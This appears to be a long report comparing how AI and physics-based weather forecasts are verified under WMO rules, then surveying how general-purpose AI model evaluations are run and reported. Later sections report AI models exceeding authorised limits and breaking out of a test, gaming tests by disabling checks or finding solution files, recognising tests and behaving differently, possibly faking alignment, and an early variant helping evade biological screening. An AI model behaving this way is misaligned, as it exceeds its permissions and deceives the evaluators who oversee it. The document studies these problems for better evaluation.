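Developers of AI weather models often use RMSE from the start of their work, rather than only to choose among nearly finished versions. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with past weather and repeatedly adjusts the model's settings to reduce the average squared error.

AI models that could rival the leading physics-based ones began to appear around 2022. ECMWF introduced a single AI forecast, AIFS Single, on 25 February 2025 and an AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, on 1 July. According to Shi (2026), NOAA launched an operational AI model that December. It uses Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained further on NOAA's analyses.

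The RMSE of an AI weather model's forecasts is easy to calculate with the existing formula, but harder to make comparable with the RMSE of a physics-based model.

### Why the existing rules fit poorly

Most AI weather models take the state of the atmosphere at one moment, predict the state a few hours later (often six), and use that prediction as the starting point for the next one. They learn to do this from a long record of past weather, usually the ERA5 reanalysis.

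An AI weather model still needs a starting point, which usually comes from a physics-based system. Haiden and colleagues explain that ECMWF starts its AI forecasts from the analysis of its physics-based model. The Manual's rule that each centre verifies against its own analysis then becomes ambiguous. If ECMWF and NOAA each ran GraphCast from their own analysis, the same model would have two "own" analyses.

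Using ERA5 as the reference instead can favor AI models, because most of them have learned to imitate it. If ERA5 is half a degree too warm over a mountain range, a model that reproduces the error will score better against ERA5 than one that predicts the true temperature. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses ERA5 as its main reference but, because of this objection, also gives some results against ECMWF's operational analyses.

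That check removes only part of the problem, because developers often train a model further, or fine-tune it, on those same operational analyses. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes six AI models from forecasting centres. Developers trained five of them on ERA5, then fine-tuned four of those on ECMWF's analyses. They trained the sixth, the German model, on a different reanalysis.

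A model can also be tested on weather that was in its training data. The monthly exchange largely avoids this because centres make their forecasts before the weather happens. But researchers usually compare new models on past dates, where overlap with the training data is a real risk.

All six AI models were trained on squared error, which favours smooth forecasts for the reasons given in the previous section. For ensembles, developers can train on the CRPS instead, as ECMWF did for AIFS ENS. ECMWF reports that NVIDIA and Google DeepMind have since adopted the same approach. The CRPS is also the score WMO requires for ensembles.

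Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, ask whether it is circular to train and judge a model with the same score, and whether using a different score would unfairly disadvantage it. They leave both questions open. Training on the CRPS isn't cheating, because an ensemble still has to give good probabilities to score well. But the usual CRPS scores each place and variable separately, so a good result doesn't show that the wind and pressure in a forecast are consistent with each other.

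Physics-based models have many physical relationships built in, such as conservation of mass. If a model designed to conserve mass fails to do so, its developers know they have made a mistake. Bröcker and colleagues call physical consistency "at best an acquired trait" in an AI model. Scientists can check an AI model's consistency in past storms, but they have less reason to expect it in future storms than they would with a physics-based model.

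AI models still produce only some of the variables that forecasters need. The ECMWF and Japanese AI models also forecast in six-hour steps, which is enough for the mandatory surface scores but not for the three-hourly ones that WMO recommends.

### How AI models score now

In upper-air forecasts, ECMWF's AI model leads its physics-based model by about a third of a day. AIFS Single and GraphCast have very similar scores. Pangu-Weather, an AI model from the Chinese company Huawei, has now fallen slightly behind ECMWF's physics-based model.

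Haiden and colleagues found that the gap between AI and physics-based models tends to shrink unless developers retrain the AI models on more recent analyses. A chart comparing the two therefore needs to show when each AI model was last trained, as well as its name.

Haiden and Chevallier compare the CRPS of AIFS ENS and the physics-based ensemble for two-metre temperature outside the tropics from August 2025 to February 2026. The table gives their overall findings for ECMWF's single and ensemble AI forecasts.

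| Forecast | AI compared with physics-based |
|---|---|
| Most upper-air and surface variables, medium range | Errors typically 5–15% smaller |
| Precipitation, medium range | About 10% better, equal to half a day to a day of lead time |
| Temperature at 2 metres | Fewer large errors, especially in calm, stable winter weather |
| Position of tropical cyclones | Errors much smaller |
| Intensity of tropical cyclones | Errors generally larger, because the forecast storms are too weak |

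At Geer's rate of 20 per cent per day, errors that are 5 to 15 per cent smaller are equivalent to a gain of between a quarter and three-quarters of a day in lead time. The gain in lead time for rain is larger than the percentage suggests, probably because rain forecasts are already poor after a few days and then get worse only slowly.

Seven months of daily forecasts make chance an unlikely explanation for differences of this size, but they are too few to judge rare events and leave out the northern spring and early summer. ECMWF upgraded both ensembles in May 2026, so the gap may have changed since then.

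The weak cyclones are part of a wider pattern. Bröcker and colleagues cite a study of Storm Ciarán, which brought record low pressure and severe winds to Britain and the rest of Europe in November 2023. The AI models generally got the storm's track and large-scale structure right, but not the strength of its winds. Physics-based models represented the smaller, damaging features better, even at similar resolution. This failure would barely change a score averaged over a hemisphere, but it could be the most important one for an emergency service.

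Some AI forecasts contain physically impossible values. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues mention AIFS forecasts with negative amounts of rain. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* describes false patterns that can appear beyond ten days, particularly under high ground, such as a patch of odd temperatures at a pressure level below the surface of the Andes. ECMWF says the version of AIFS ENS it introduced in May 2026 limits some variables to improve physical consistency. Such limits can rule out negative rain, but a forecast can stay within them and still have winds that don't match its pressure field.

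### A common test for three kinds of model

WMO's main project for comparing AI and physics-based models is the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project (WP-MIP). It began as a proposal to WMO's Working Group on Numerical Experimentation in late 2024. ECMWF explains that companies, universities and individual centres had been evaluating AI models separately, and that WMO's members needed guidance on using them.

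By July 2026, eleven institutions had contributed: the national services or research centres of Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, Germany, Japan, Russia and South Korea, as well as ECMWF and two American organisations. The archive held 42 sets of forecasts and took up 31 terabytes. Contributors can add new forecasts but cannot change old ones.

The project includes hybrid models as well as AI and physics-based ones. In the current hybrids, a physics-based model runs with its largest weather patterns continually nudged towards those in an AI forecast. The physics-based model supplies the smaller features and the variables that the AI model lacks.

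The test works as follows:

- Each model makes 122 ten-day forecasts, starting every third day from 1 January to 29 December 2024. The gaps make the forecasts more independent of one another.
- Contributors supply their results every six hours on a 0.25° grid, which has about 36 times as many points as the exchange's 1.5° grid.
- In one set of forecasts, each model starts from its own centre's analysis. In another, every model starts from ECMWF's.
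- The organisers verify each forecast against five analyses, from Britain, Canada, ECMWF, Russia and the United States, and give all five equal weight.

The organisers chose 2024 for the test because many AI models had been trained on data up to 2022 and fine-tuned on later data. A longer test would have included more extreme weather, but it would also have overlapped with the training years.

Using five analyses reduces the advantage a forecast gains from sharing errors with one of them. Suppose a forecast has an RMSE of 8 metres against the analysis that shares its errors and 11 metres against each of the other four. Averaging the five squared errors gives an RMSE of 10.5 metres, so the advantage falls from 3 metres to 0.5 metres. Averaging would not remove errors that all five analyses share, and the centres use many of the same observations.

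### First results from WP-MIP

The first results cover temperature at 500 hPa and the energy of the winds at 250 hPa. To check for smoothing, the organisers compare the kinetic energy of the forecast winds with that of ECMWF's analysis, separately for weather features of each size:

Amplitude ratio = √[(1/N) Σ(forecast energy / analysed energy)]

N is the number of forecasts. A ratio of 1 means features of that size have the right strength. If the forecasts contain 64 per cent of the analysed energy, the ratio is 0.8, and the winds at that scale are about 20 per cent too weak.

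| Type of model | RMSE of temperature | Wind energy on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | ECMWF leads when each centre uses its own analysis | Mostly realistic, but the Brazilian model is too smooth |
| AI | Canadian, Japanese and American models are close to ECMWF's physics-based model, and ECMWF's AI model does better | Too low for features smaller than about 2,000 km |
| Hybrid | Canadian and British models are close to ECMWF's physics-based model | Mostly similar to the physics-based model in each hybrid |

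After day 7, the Chinese model had the lowest error of all the AI models. But its winds had already lost significant energy in features about 8,000 kilometres across, and its forecasts resembled an ensemble mean. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues think this came from training the model to reduce its errors out to day 10.

The German AI model kept more realistic variation than the other AI models, but its errors grew faster. Its developers trained it only on single three-hour steps. A ranking by RMSE would put the Chinese model far ahead of it after the first week, while a ranking by energy would reverse the order.

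The hybrids had errors 0.1 to 0.2 K larger than the AI forecasts that guided them. The organisers attribute this to the double penalty on the smaller features that the physics-based models add. A forecaster might accept the larger errors to get storms of the right strength.

When every model started from ECMWF's analysis, all the physics-based models improved, and the German model's error became indistinguishable from that of ECMWF's own model. For this variable, ECMWF's lead over the German service therefore seems to come from its analysis, not its forecast model.

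The Canadian and American AI models also did better between days 3 and 7 when they started from ECMWF's analysis. That analysis may be more accurate, or the models may do best with data that resemble their training data, which included ERA5 and ECMWF's analyses.

The organisers plan to distinguish between these explanations using the German AI model, which was never trained on ECMWF data. If it also improves with ECMWF's analysis, accuracy is the more likely reason. If it doesn't, they will need further training experiments with the Canadian and American models.

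### What WMO has decided so far

Much of the discussion about new rules has taken place at workshops. The first, held by the University of Reading in June 2024, covered the statistics of AI forecasts, the design of benchmarks (shared tests for comparing models) and physical realism. Bröcker and colleagues report that participants disagreed about whether funding agencies and large institutions should organise the benchmarks or whether a few volunteers could start them.

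The second workshop, in June 2025, added false patterns and forecast errors over whole areas to the agenda, according to the programme in the University of Reading's *Ver-AI 2025 Workshop on Verification of AI-Based Meteorological Forecasts* (2025). WMO's weather research programme helped pay for the third, in June 2026. The University of Reading's *Ver-AI workshop on Verification of AI-Based Meteorological Forecasts, Reading 2026* (2026) still described the assessment of AI forecasts as "very incomplete".

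The Montreal workshop of October 2025 addressed the needs of operational centres. Its host, Environment and Climate Change Canada, expected it to inform the revision of WMO's standard, but WMO's *Workshop* (2025) said only that the work "could feed into recommendations" in future.

WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) reports that more than 200 experts took part. Afterwards, the WP-MIP community agreed on a plan for testing AI and physics-based models in the same way. Besides the usual scores, the plan covers physical consistency, extremes, tropical cyclones and regions that global studies often neglect, including Africa, South Asia and South America. It is meant to support future standards but does not change the Manual.

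WMO's governing bodies have so far dealt mainly with strategy and participation. WMO's *List of Resolutions Decisions Recommendations* shows that the Executive Council adopted policy guidance in 2025 on contributions from "non-traditional sources", including those using AI, and set up a Joint Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence. WMO reports that the council also planned technical guidelines for AI-based prediction. WMO's *Cg-Ext(2025) resolutions* (2025) records that an extraordinary session of Congress called in October 2025 for a new WIPPS strategy that includes AI. WMO (2026) lists that strategy on the provisional agenda for November 2026, alongside the amendments to the Manual.

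AI models do not seem to have entered the score exchange yet. ECMWF's introduction to the deterministic lead centre describes numerical weather prediction by WMO's centres and does not mention AI. In their yearly evaluation, Haiden and colleagues present the exchanged scores and the AI scores in separate sections, although one long-term chart shows AI models alongside several global centres.

The file format would be a small obstacle because surface score files already identify the model as well as the centre. A centre could send one file for its physics-based model and another for its AI model. WMO would first have to decide which analysis the AI model should use as its reference.

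### Whether private developers can take part

The score exchange is for WMO-designated centres, which do not include technology companies. Companies' models can still appear in comparisons if someone else runs them, as ECMWF has done with GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The scores then apply to the model as ECMWF runs it, which may not be the newest version or the one the company sells.

WMO intends to give companies a larger role. Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting the Future* that private companies and universities should be able to contribute to WIPPS, especially with AI, but that WMO is still working out how. They want such contributions to be open, transparent and traceable. A company that keeps its training data secret might find this difficult, and nobody else could check whether those data overlap with a test period.

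WP-MIP is open to forecasts from companies and universities, but all eleven contributors so far are public bodies. Private teams have joined the AI Weather Quest, an ECMWF contest for forecasts several weeks ahead. ECMWF publishes a leaderboard with weekly scores. Five teams presented their methods at award webinars, including one with members from Microsoft and several universities.

Bröcker and colleagues give a good reason for applying common rules to companies too. Anyone who supplies forecasts has an incentive to overrate them, and can do so even with objective scores by choosing the variables, periods and measures that make the forecasts look best. A fixed list of mandatory scores makes this harder. Bröcker and colleagues also suggest independent reports on AI models, similar to consumer tests, perhaps with professional societies checking both public and private models.

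### The choices ahead

**Which analysis to use.** The current Manual favours each centre's own analysis. WP-MIP's organisers prefer several analyses, to reduce the advantage a centre gains from being scored against its own. A single common analysis would be simpler, but choosing ECMWF's would give an advantage to the many AI models trained on ECMWF data. Using several analyses therefore seems the fairest way to compare AI and physics-based models. It would take more work, because either every centre would have to obtain the others' analyses each month or the lead centre would have to collect the forecasts and score them.

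Bröcker and colleagues want benchmarks to include observations as well as analyses, although they acknowledge that using observations properly takes expertise. Observations would also suit newer AI models that learn directly from measurements and may never produce a conventional analysis.

The exchange already includes radiosonde and surface scores, so WMO could make these the main basis for comparing AI models without a new procedure. However, in regions with few observations, ERA5 depends heavily on its underlying physics-based model, so AI models have learned from less reliable data there. The same lack of observations makes the resulting errors harder to detect with these scores.

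WMO wants to avoid overlap between training and test data for both AI and traditional models. WP-MIP did this by testing on a recent year, 2024, but its organisers expect future models to train on that year too, and they have not yet designed a replacement. Bröcker and colleagues add that developers may be tempted to tune their models to any standard test set.

Live forecasts offer the best protection against models being trained on the weather they are scored on, because that weather has not happened yet. But centres calculate their upper-air scores after the month has ended, and AI models run so quickly that a centre could retrain one on that month's weather, rerun the forecasts and submit the better scores. WMO could prevent this by requiring centres to deposit their forecasts before the dates they cover.

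**Whether to require measures of realism.** *What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben-Bouallègue, 2026) describes a move from verification to "falsification", which means looking for evidence that a forecast could not be a real state of the atmosphere. WP-MIP's organisers plan several such tests, and consider good results on traditional scores necessary but not sufficient. They also plan to have operational forecasters judge rain forecasts without knowing which model produced them.

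Bröcker and colleagues support basic physical checks and argue that scientists should also test AI models on things the models do badly. But they see no easy way to turn this into a fixed set of scores, since experts often find such faults by looking at maps. Bröcker and colleagues also warn against holding AI models to a higher standard than physics-based ones.

Applying the same checks to every model would address that last concern. The simplest first step would be to make the activity scores mandatory, because WMO has already defined them and every centre has the data to calculate them. They would reveal smoothing as strong as that in the Chinese AI model's forecasts. They would be less useful for detecting the loss of smaller features, because the 1.5° grid removes the finest detail and each score combines features of all sizes. Detecting that loss would require a measure such as WP-MIP's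 energy ratios, which WMO would have to add to the standard.

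## How AI model evaluations are reported now

Developers of general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, have no equivalent of the monthly exchange of weather forecast scores. Each developer decides which tests to run on a new model, runs them in its own way and publishes the results at launch. Independent testers, leaderboards and government institutes also publish their own results, often for the same model under different conditions.

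An AI model evaluation is a test of a model's abilities or behaviour, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used in one. The evaluation protocol is everything about how the test is run: the model version, the prompts (the written instructions the model receives), the tools, the number of attempts, the budget and the grading.

### Who runs the tests

| Where results appear | Who runs the tests | What the public gets |
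|---|---|---|
| Launch page | Mostly the developer | Headline scores and charts |
| System card | Mostly the developer | A long report, chiefly on safety |
| Independent test before release | An outside group with early access | A summary or technical report |
| Benchmark leaderboard | Often the organisation that wrote the test | Scores, sometimes with costs |
| Preference leaderboard | Members of the public, who vote | A ranking |
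| Government test | A national institute | Often a section of the developer's system card |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a typical system card. It covers attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, health advice, invented facts, whether the model follows restrictions, and how easily people can monitor its reasoning. Two sections cover outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research, a private one. OpenAI ran most of the other tests itself, so readers have to trust its work, much as users of upper-air weather scores have to trust each forecasting centre's.

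OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November with a later version of the model, includes a public change log. The ensemble weather exchange does not require one, so a centre can overwrite a file without noting what it changed.

Outside testers can find things that change the product. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one case. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, got access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

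SecureBio tested several variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards. In one benchmark, SecureBio asked for help evading biological screening. An early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards always refused.

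Depending on the variant tested, "GPT-6.2 Astra" could therefore have had a refusal rate of 100 per cent or close to zero on the same test within three weeks. If a score were labelled only with the model's name, readers could not tell which variant it came from.

### One model, two setups

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation, provides the clearest measurements of how much the protocol matters. A model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal as it plays. The score depends on whether the model finishes and how few actions it needs.

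The model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what information it retains. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every developer and lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent with this harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reran the test, this time keeping the reasoning and summarising old parts of the conversation instead of cutting them off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

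ARC Prize replied that it leaves out settings specific to one developer so that its official comparisons are fair. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. Both arguments are reasonable, because someone choosing a product wants to know how well it works with its normal software, while someone comparing the models themselves wants that software to be the same.

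By September, ARC Prize was reporting both kinds of result. Its "provider adapter" harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gap in points |
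|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

This comes close to a controlled experiment, because the model and the benchmark stayed the same. Changing the harness changed the score by 36 to 81 points. Changing the effort changed it by up to 45 points with the standard harness but by only about 3 with the adapter. A researcher who tested only one harness could therefore conclude that effort matters a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which one they used.

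Oddly, the score for low effort is worse than the score for none. The difference could be chance or a real effect, and ARC Prize gives no error bars that would help tell which.

With the standard harness, the run without extra reasoning cost $49,791 and the run at maximum effort only $26,098, probably because the model made many more moves when it reasoned less. If a tester had set a limit of $30,000 per run, only the run at maximum effort would have stayed within it.

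The setup can also change the ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for newer models. The higher figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's *Results* and apparently also comes from the adapter.

| Model | Developer | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 49.8% | 97.5% |

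Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points on the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. Gemini 4 Argon is more than 30 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard harness but almost level with it when the adapter is used.

Readers can easily miss the change of setup because ARC Prize's table of results has a single column for ARC-AGI-3. It lists 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 in September, which looks like a gain of 92 points in two months. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, a smaller but still very large gain of 55 points.

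OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9 per cent figure in its opening paragraph. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that ARC Prize published both numbers on the day of the launch.

### Tools, attempts and hosting

ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game, the model wrote a program to find routes, then wrote others to handle guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

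The number of attempts can matter as much as the tools. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each task on each attempt, and a tester lets it try five times:

| Method of counting | Score |
|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 30% |
| At least one attempt out of five is right | 83% |
| At least three attempts out of five are right | 16% |

All three methods are legitimate. The second suits a programmer who can check each answer automatically, and the third suits someone who would take the most common answer. But two equally good models may appear on a chart at 83 per cent and 30 per cent if they were scored by different methods.

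Effort settings can also determine which model leads a composite index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis at its maximum effort setting, but one level lower it tied with its leading rivals at a score of 62.

Evaluation results can depend on which company hosts the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government institutes, warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different abilities. For example, one may store the model's numbers less precisely to save money, or limit how much text it can handle. Answers can also vary between runs, even when the tester has set the model's randomness to zero.

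### Publishing the best result

A developer can also raise its published score by testing many versions and reporting only one. The best-known evidence concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. On the usual scale:

Chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

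*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. Under the site's rating formula, a model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win 64 per cent of the votes between them, instead of 50 per cent.

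Some of this gain can be luck. If ten equally good variants have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by entering several variants of their own, and found that a company could gain an advantage even when the underlying models were identical.

The simulated 100-point gain is harder to interpret. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a gain of that size from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. Chance should produce far less variation than that after thousands of votes, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the variants. A company could fairly reply that choosing and releasing its best version is product development.

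The strength of that defence depends on which votes count. Luck still inflates the gain if the site publishes the score that led the company to choose the variant, but not if it scores the variant on new votes collected after the release. Even with new votes, a company with ten private entries has the advantage of learning much more about what the voters like.

Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed closed commercial models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them, which gave the closed models' developers more data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) discusses these findings and concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, rather than how well models handle long and consequential tasks.

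Choosing which benchmarks to show is simpler and needs no private testing. The launch page for GPT-6 Astra in September opened with charts for five benchmarks. Mowshowitz lists nine for GPT-6.2 in November, including only two of the original five. OpenAI had a good reason to drop some, since GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 per cent on one mathematics benchmark and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which left almost no room for improvement. But the change makes it harder to follow progress from one model to the next. Mowshowitz considers the nine "somewhat selected", and one of them is internal to OpenAI.

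In the weather exchange, a missing mandatory score leaves a visible gap. Omitted AI results are harder to spot because there is no list of results that developers should publish. For example, an EconoTimes article on the two ARC-AGI-3 scores (Mercer, 2026) reported that OpenAI published no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically useful work. The omission may have a harmless explanation, such as a new edition of the benchmark.

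### Leaked questions

AI models learn from vast amounts of text, which may include the questions and answers of a public benchmark. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of the questions on a 200-question test without having memorised the answers, but it has memorised the answers to 30 of them. It will get those 30 right, plus 60 per cent of the other 170, for a total of 132. Its score will be 66 per cent instead of 60, which could put it ahead of a better model.

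The main defence is to keep the questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers report the best scores only for private and semi-private task sets, to limit leaks and overfitting, which means tuning a system too closely to one test. Secrecy is weaker when the model runs on its developer's computers, because the tester has to send the questions there. It also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes.

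NIST, the American standards institute, has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the first tests will cover models that handle both images and text.

A model that can use tools may be able to cheat on a test without having memorised the answers. NAAIMES lists several shortcuts: searching for the answers online, switching off the parts of a test that fail, and finding solution files left in the test environment. It recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it and searching the records of each run for signs of cheating. Without those records, a high score could come from skill or from a shortcut.

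### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a weather model, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and it may then behave differently.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 per cent of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, testers will see it break the rule in only 2 per cent of them. Making the model better at recognising tests would lower that figure further without making the model safer.

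OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reports results from an evaluation that OpenAI designed after its models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. It uses very difficult or impossible tasks to test whether a model will go beyond what it is allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

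The fall from 48 per cent to zero is too large to be chance in any test of reasonable size, but the true rate may not be zero. If OpenAI had tried 100 independent tasks, for example, it could still be as high as 3 per cent. In *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critic on the forum LessWrong also gives test awareness as a reason to question the result, and cannot rule out that the model was only pretending to share OpenAI's aims.

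OpenAI looks for "metagaming", which is when a model reasons about how someone is testing or grading it. The GPT-6 Astra card has a section on it.

NAAIMES advises evaluators to report any signs of test awareness alongside the score. It warns that a model may detect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to measure this unstated awareness. Test awareness is a more serious problem than leaked questions because replacing the questions does not solve it.

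### What the existing standards require

Several organisations have written guidance on running and reporting these tests, but nobody has the authority that WMO has over its designated centres.

| Standard | Latest version | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Initial public draft, open for comment until 31 March 2026 | Voluntary practices for automated benchmarks |
| NAAIMES guide | July 2026 | Advice for outside evaluators |
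| STREAM | Version 1, August 2025 | Checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests |
| EU code of practice | Safety and security chapter, Appendix 3 | Requirements for developers that sign it |
| Every Eval Ever | June 2026 | Common file format for results |

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES was still citing the initial draft in July. The draft concentrates on what models can do. In the comment *NIST benchmark reliability*, researchers at Princeton urged NIST to treat reliability as a goal in its own right. A model with an average score of 80 per cent might always solve the same four-fifths of the tasks, or it might solve each task four times out of five. In the second case, it would have only a 33 per cent chance of solving a given task five times in a row.

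The NAAIMES guide covers the protocol in more detail than the other documents. It separates grading, which should always be the same for every model, from the way testers get answers out of a model, which may vary. If the aim is to measure the most a model can do, a prompt that suits one model may be unfair to another. ARC Prize's two harnesses follow much the same distinction.

Testers who adapt their prompts to a model can overestimate its performance, just as forecasters can by tuning a model to past weather. NAAIMES therefore recommends using two to five questions for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score.

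This makes the final score more honest but less precise. The standard error of a score is:

Standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. A model that gets 90 per cent on 200 questions has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 points either way. If the tester reserves only 50 questions for the final score, the interval widens to about 8 points either way.

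NAAIMES says that evaluators should report standard errors or intervals, and NIST has published AI 800-3 on better ways to calculate them. NIST tested a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical model that can account for differences in difficulty between questions, on results from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks. In many cases, this method measured the uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

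Results for individual questions would help even more, for the same reason that daily scores help in comparing weather centres. Suppose one model gets 180 of 200 questions right and another gets 184. Using only the totals, the difference is 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 5.6 points either way. If the individual results show that the models differed on only 10 questions, and the second model got seven of those right, the interval shrinks to 3.1 points either way. The second model still isn't clearly better, but comparing the models question by question takes far fewer questions to determine whether it is.

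NAAIMES tells evaluators to keep complete logs of questions, answers and grading, along with the model version, the hosting company and all the settings, but keeping these logs does not make them public. It also recommends giving each test a version number that shows whether its designers have changed it substantially, added to it or only fixed a bug. Its guide does not fully cover AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, even though many of the headline results in 2026 came from agents. The guide also does not cover how to interpret results.

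*Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a common format that can store results from leaderboards, research papers and test software. Each record lists who ran the test, the model, the settings and how the score was calculated. It can also include the answers to individual questions when these are available. About 150 researchers and other specialists commented on the design. A shared format makes differences in protocol visible, but it does not remove them or supply results that a developer never published.

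*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a standard for system cards, covering only tests related to chemical and biological weapons. A report scores one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets, and zero otherwise. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three developers' reports from the spring of 2025, all published before STREAM. The comparison therefore shows what developers were already disclosing, but not whether any of them have since adopted the standard.

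The EU code carries more weight because it helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to NAAIMES, Appendix 3 requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result does not come from a flaw in the test), external validity (the result carries over to real use) and reproducibility (someone else can obtain the same result). These are demanding standards for the quality of each test, but two developers could both meet them with different benchmarks and harnesses, which would leave readers unable to compare their results.

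### Joint tests by government institutes

NAAIMES stands for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

Members ran their first joint test that month. The second, from February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) names Singapore, Japan and Britain as the leaders of the second test.

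The third joint testing exercise, published on 17 July 2025, looked at AI agents. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information among the subjects. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. UK AISI's list of participants includes every member of the network except the United States.

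The United States has been active in the network's work on methods. In December 2025 its AI standards centre, part of NIST, hosted a meeting in San Diego about automated evaluations. NIST (2026) reports that the meeting produced a preliminary consensus that reflected many of the centre's own efforts, including the draft AI 800-2. The network published its guide in July 2026.

The three exercises were meant to improve the members' testing methods, so they do not provide a regular ranking of models. In this respect they resemble the one-off weather comparisons of the 1970s.

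## Designing an exchange of AI evaluation scores

No well-known proposal for AI evaluation seems to be modelled on the weather exchange. AI researchers have borrowed tools from meteorology, such as the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950, but not the monthly routine in which weather centres use such scores. Much of that routine would also work for AI models, although the tests would need more protection than weather observations do.

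### What carries over

| Part of the weather exchange | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|
| Small mandatory set of scores | Four or five tests that every developer's main model takes |
| Common climatology and frozen forecasting system | An old model that the collector runs through every test |
| Lead centre | A collector that develops no models of its own |
| Monthly submission | A monthly record, and another at each release |
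| Yearly report of changes | A notice with every new version |
| Counts and reliability tables | The result of every attempt at every task |
| Old and new rules side by side | Both tests on the same models for several months |

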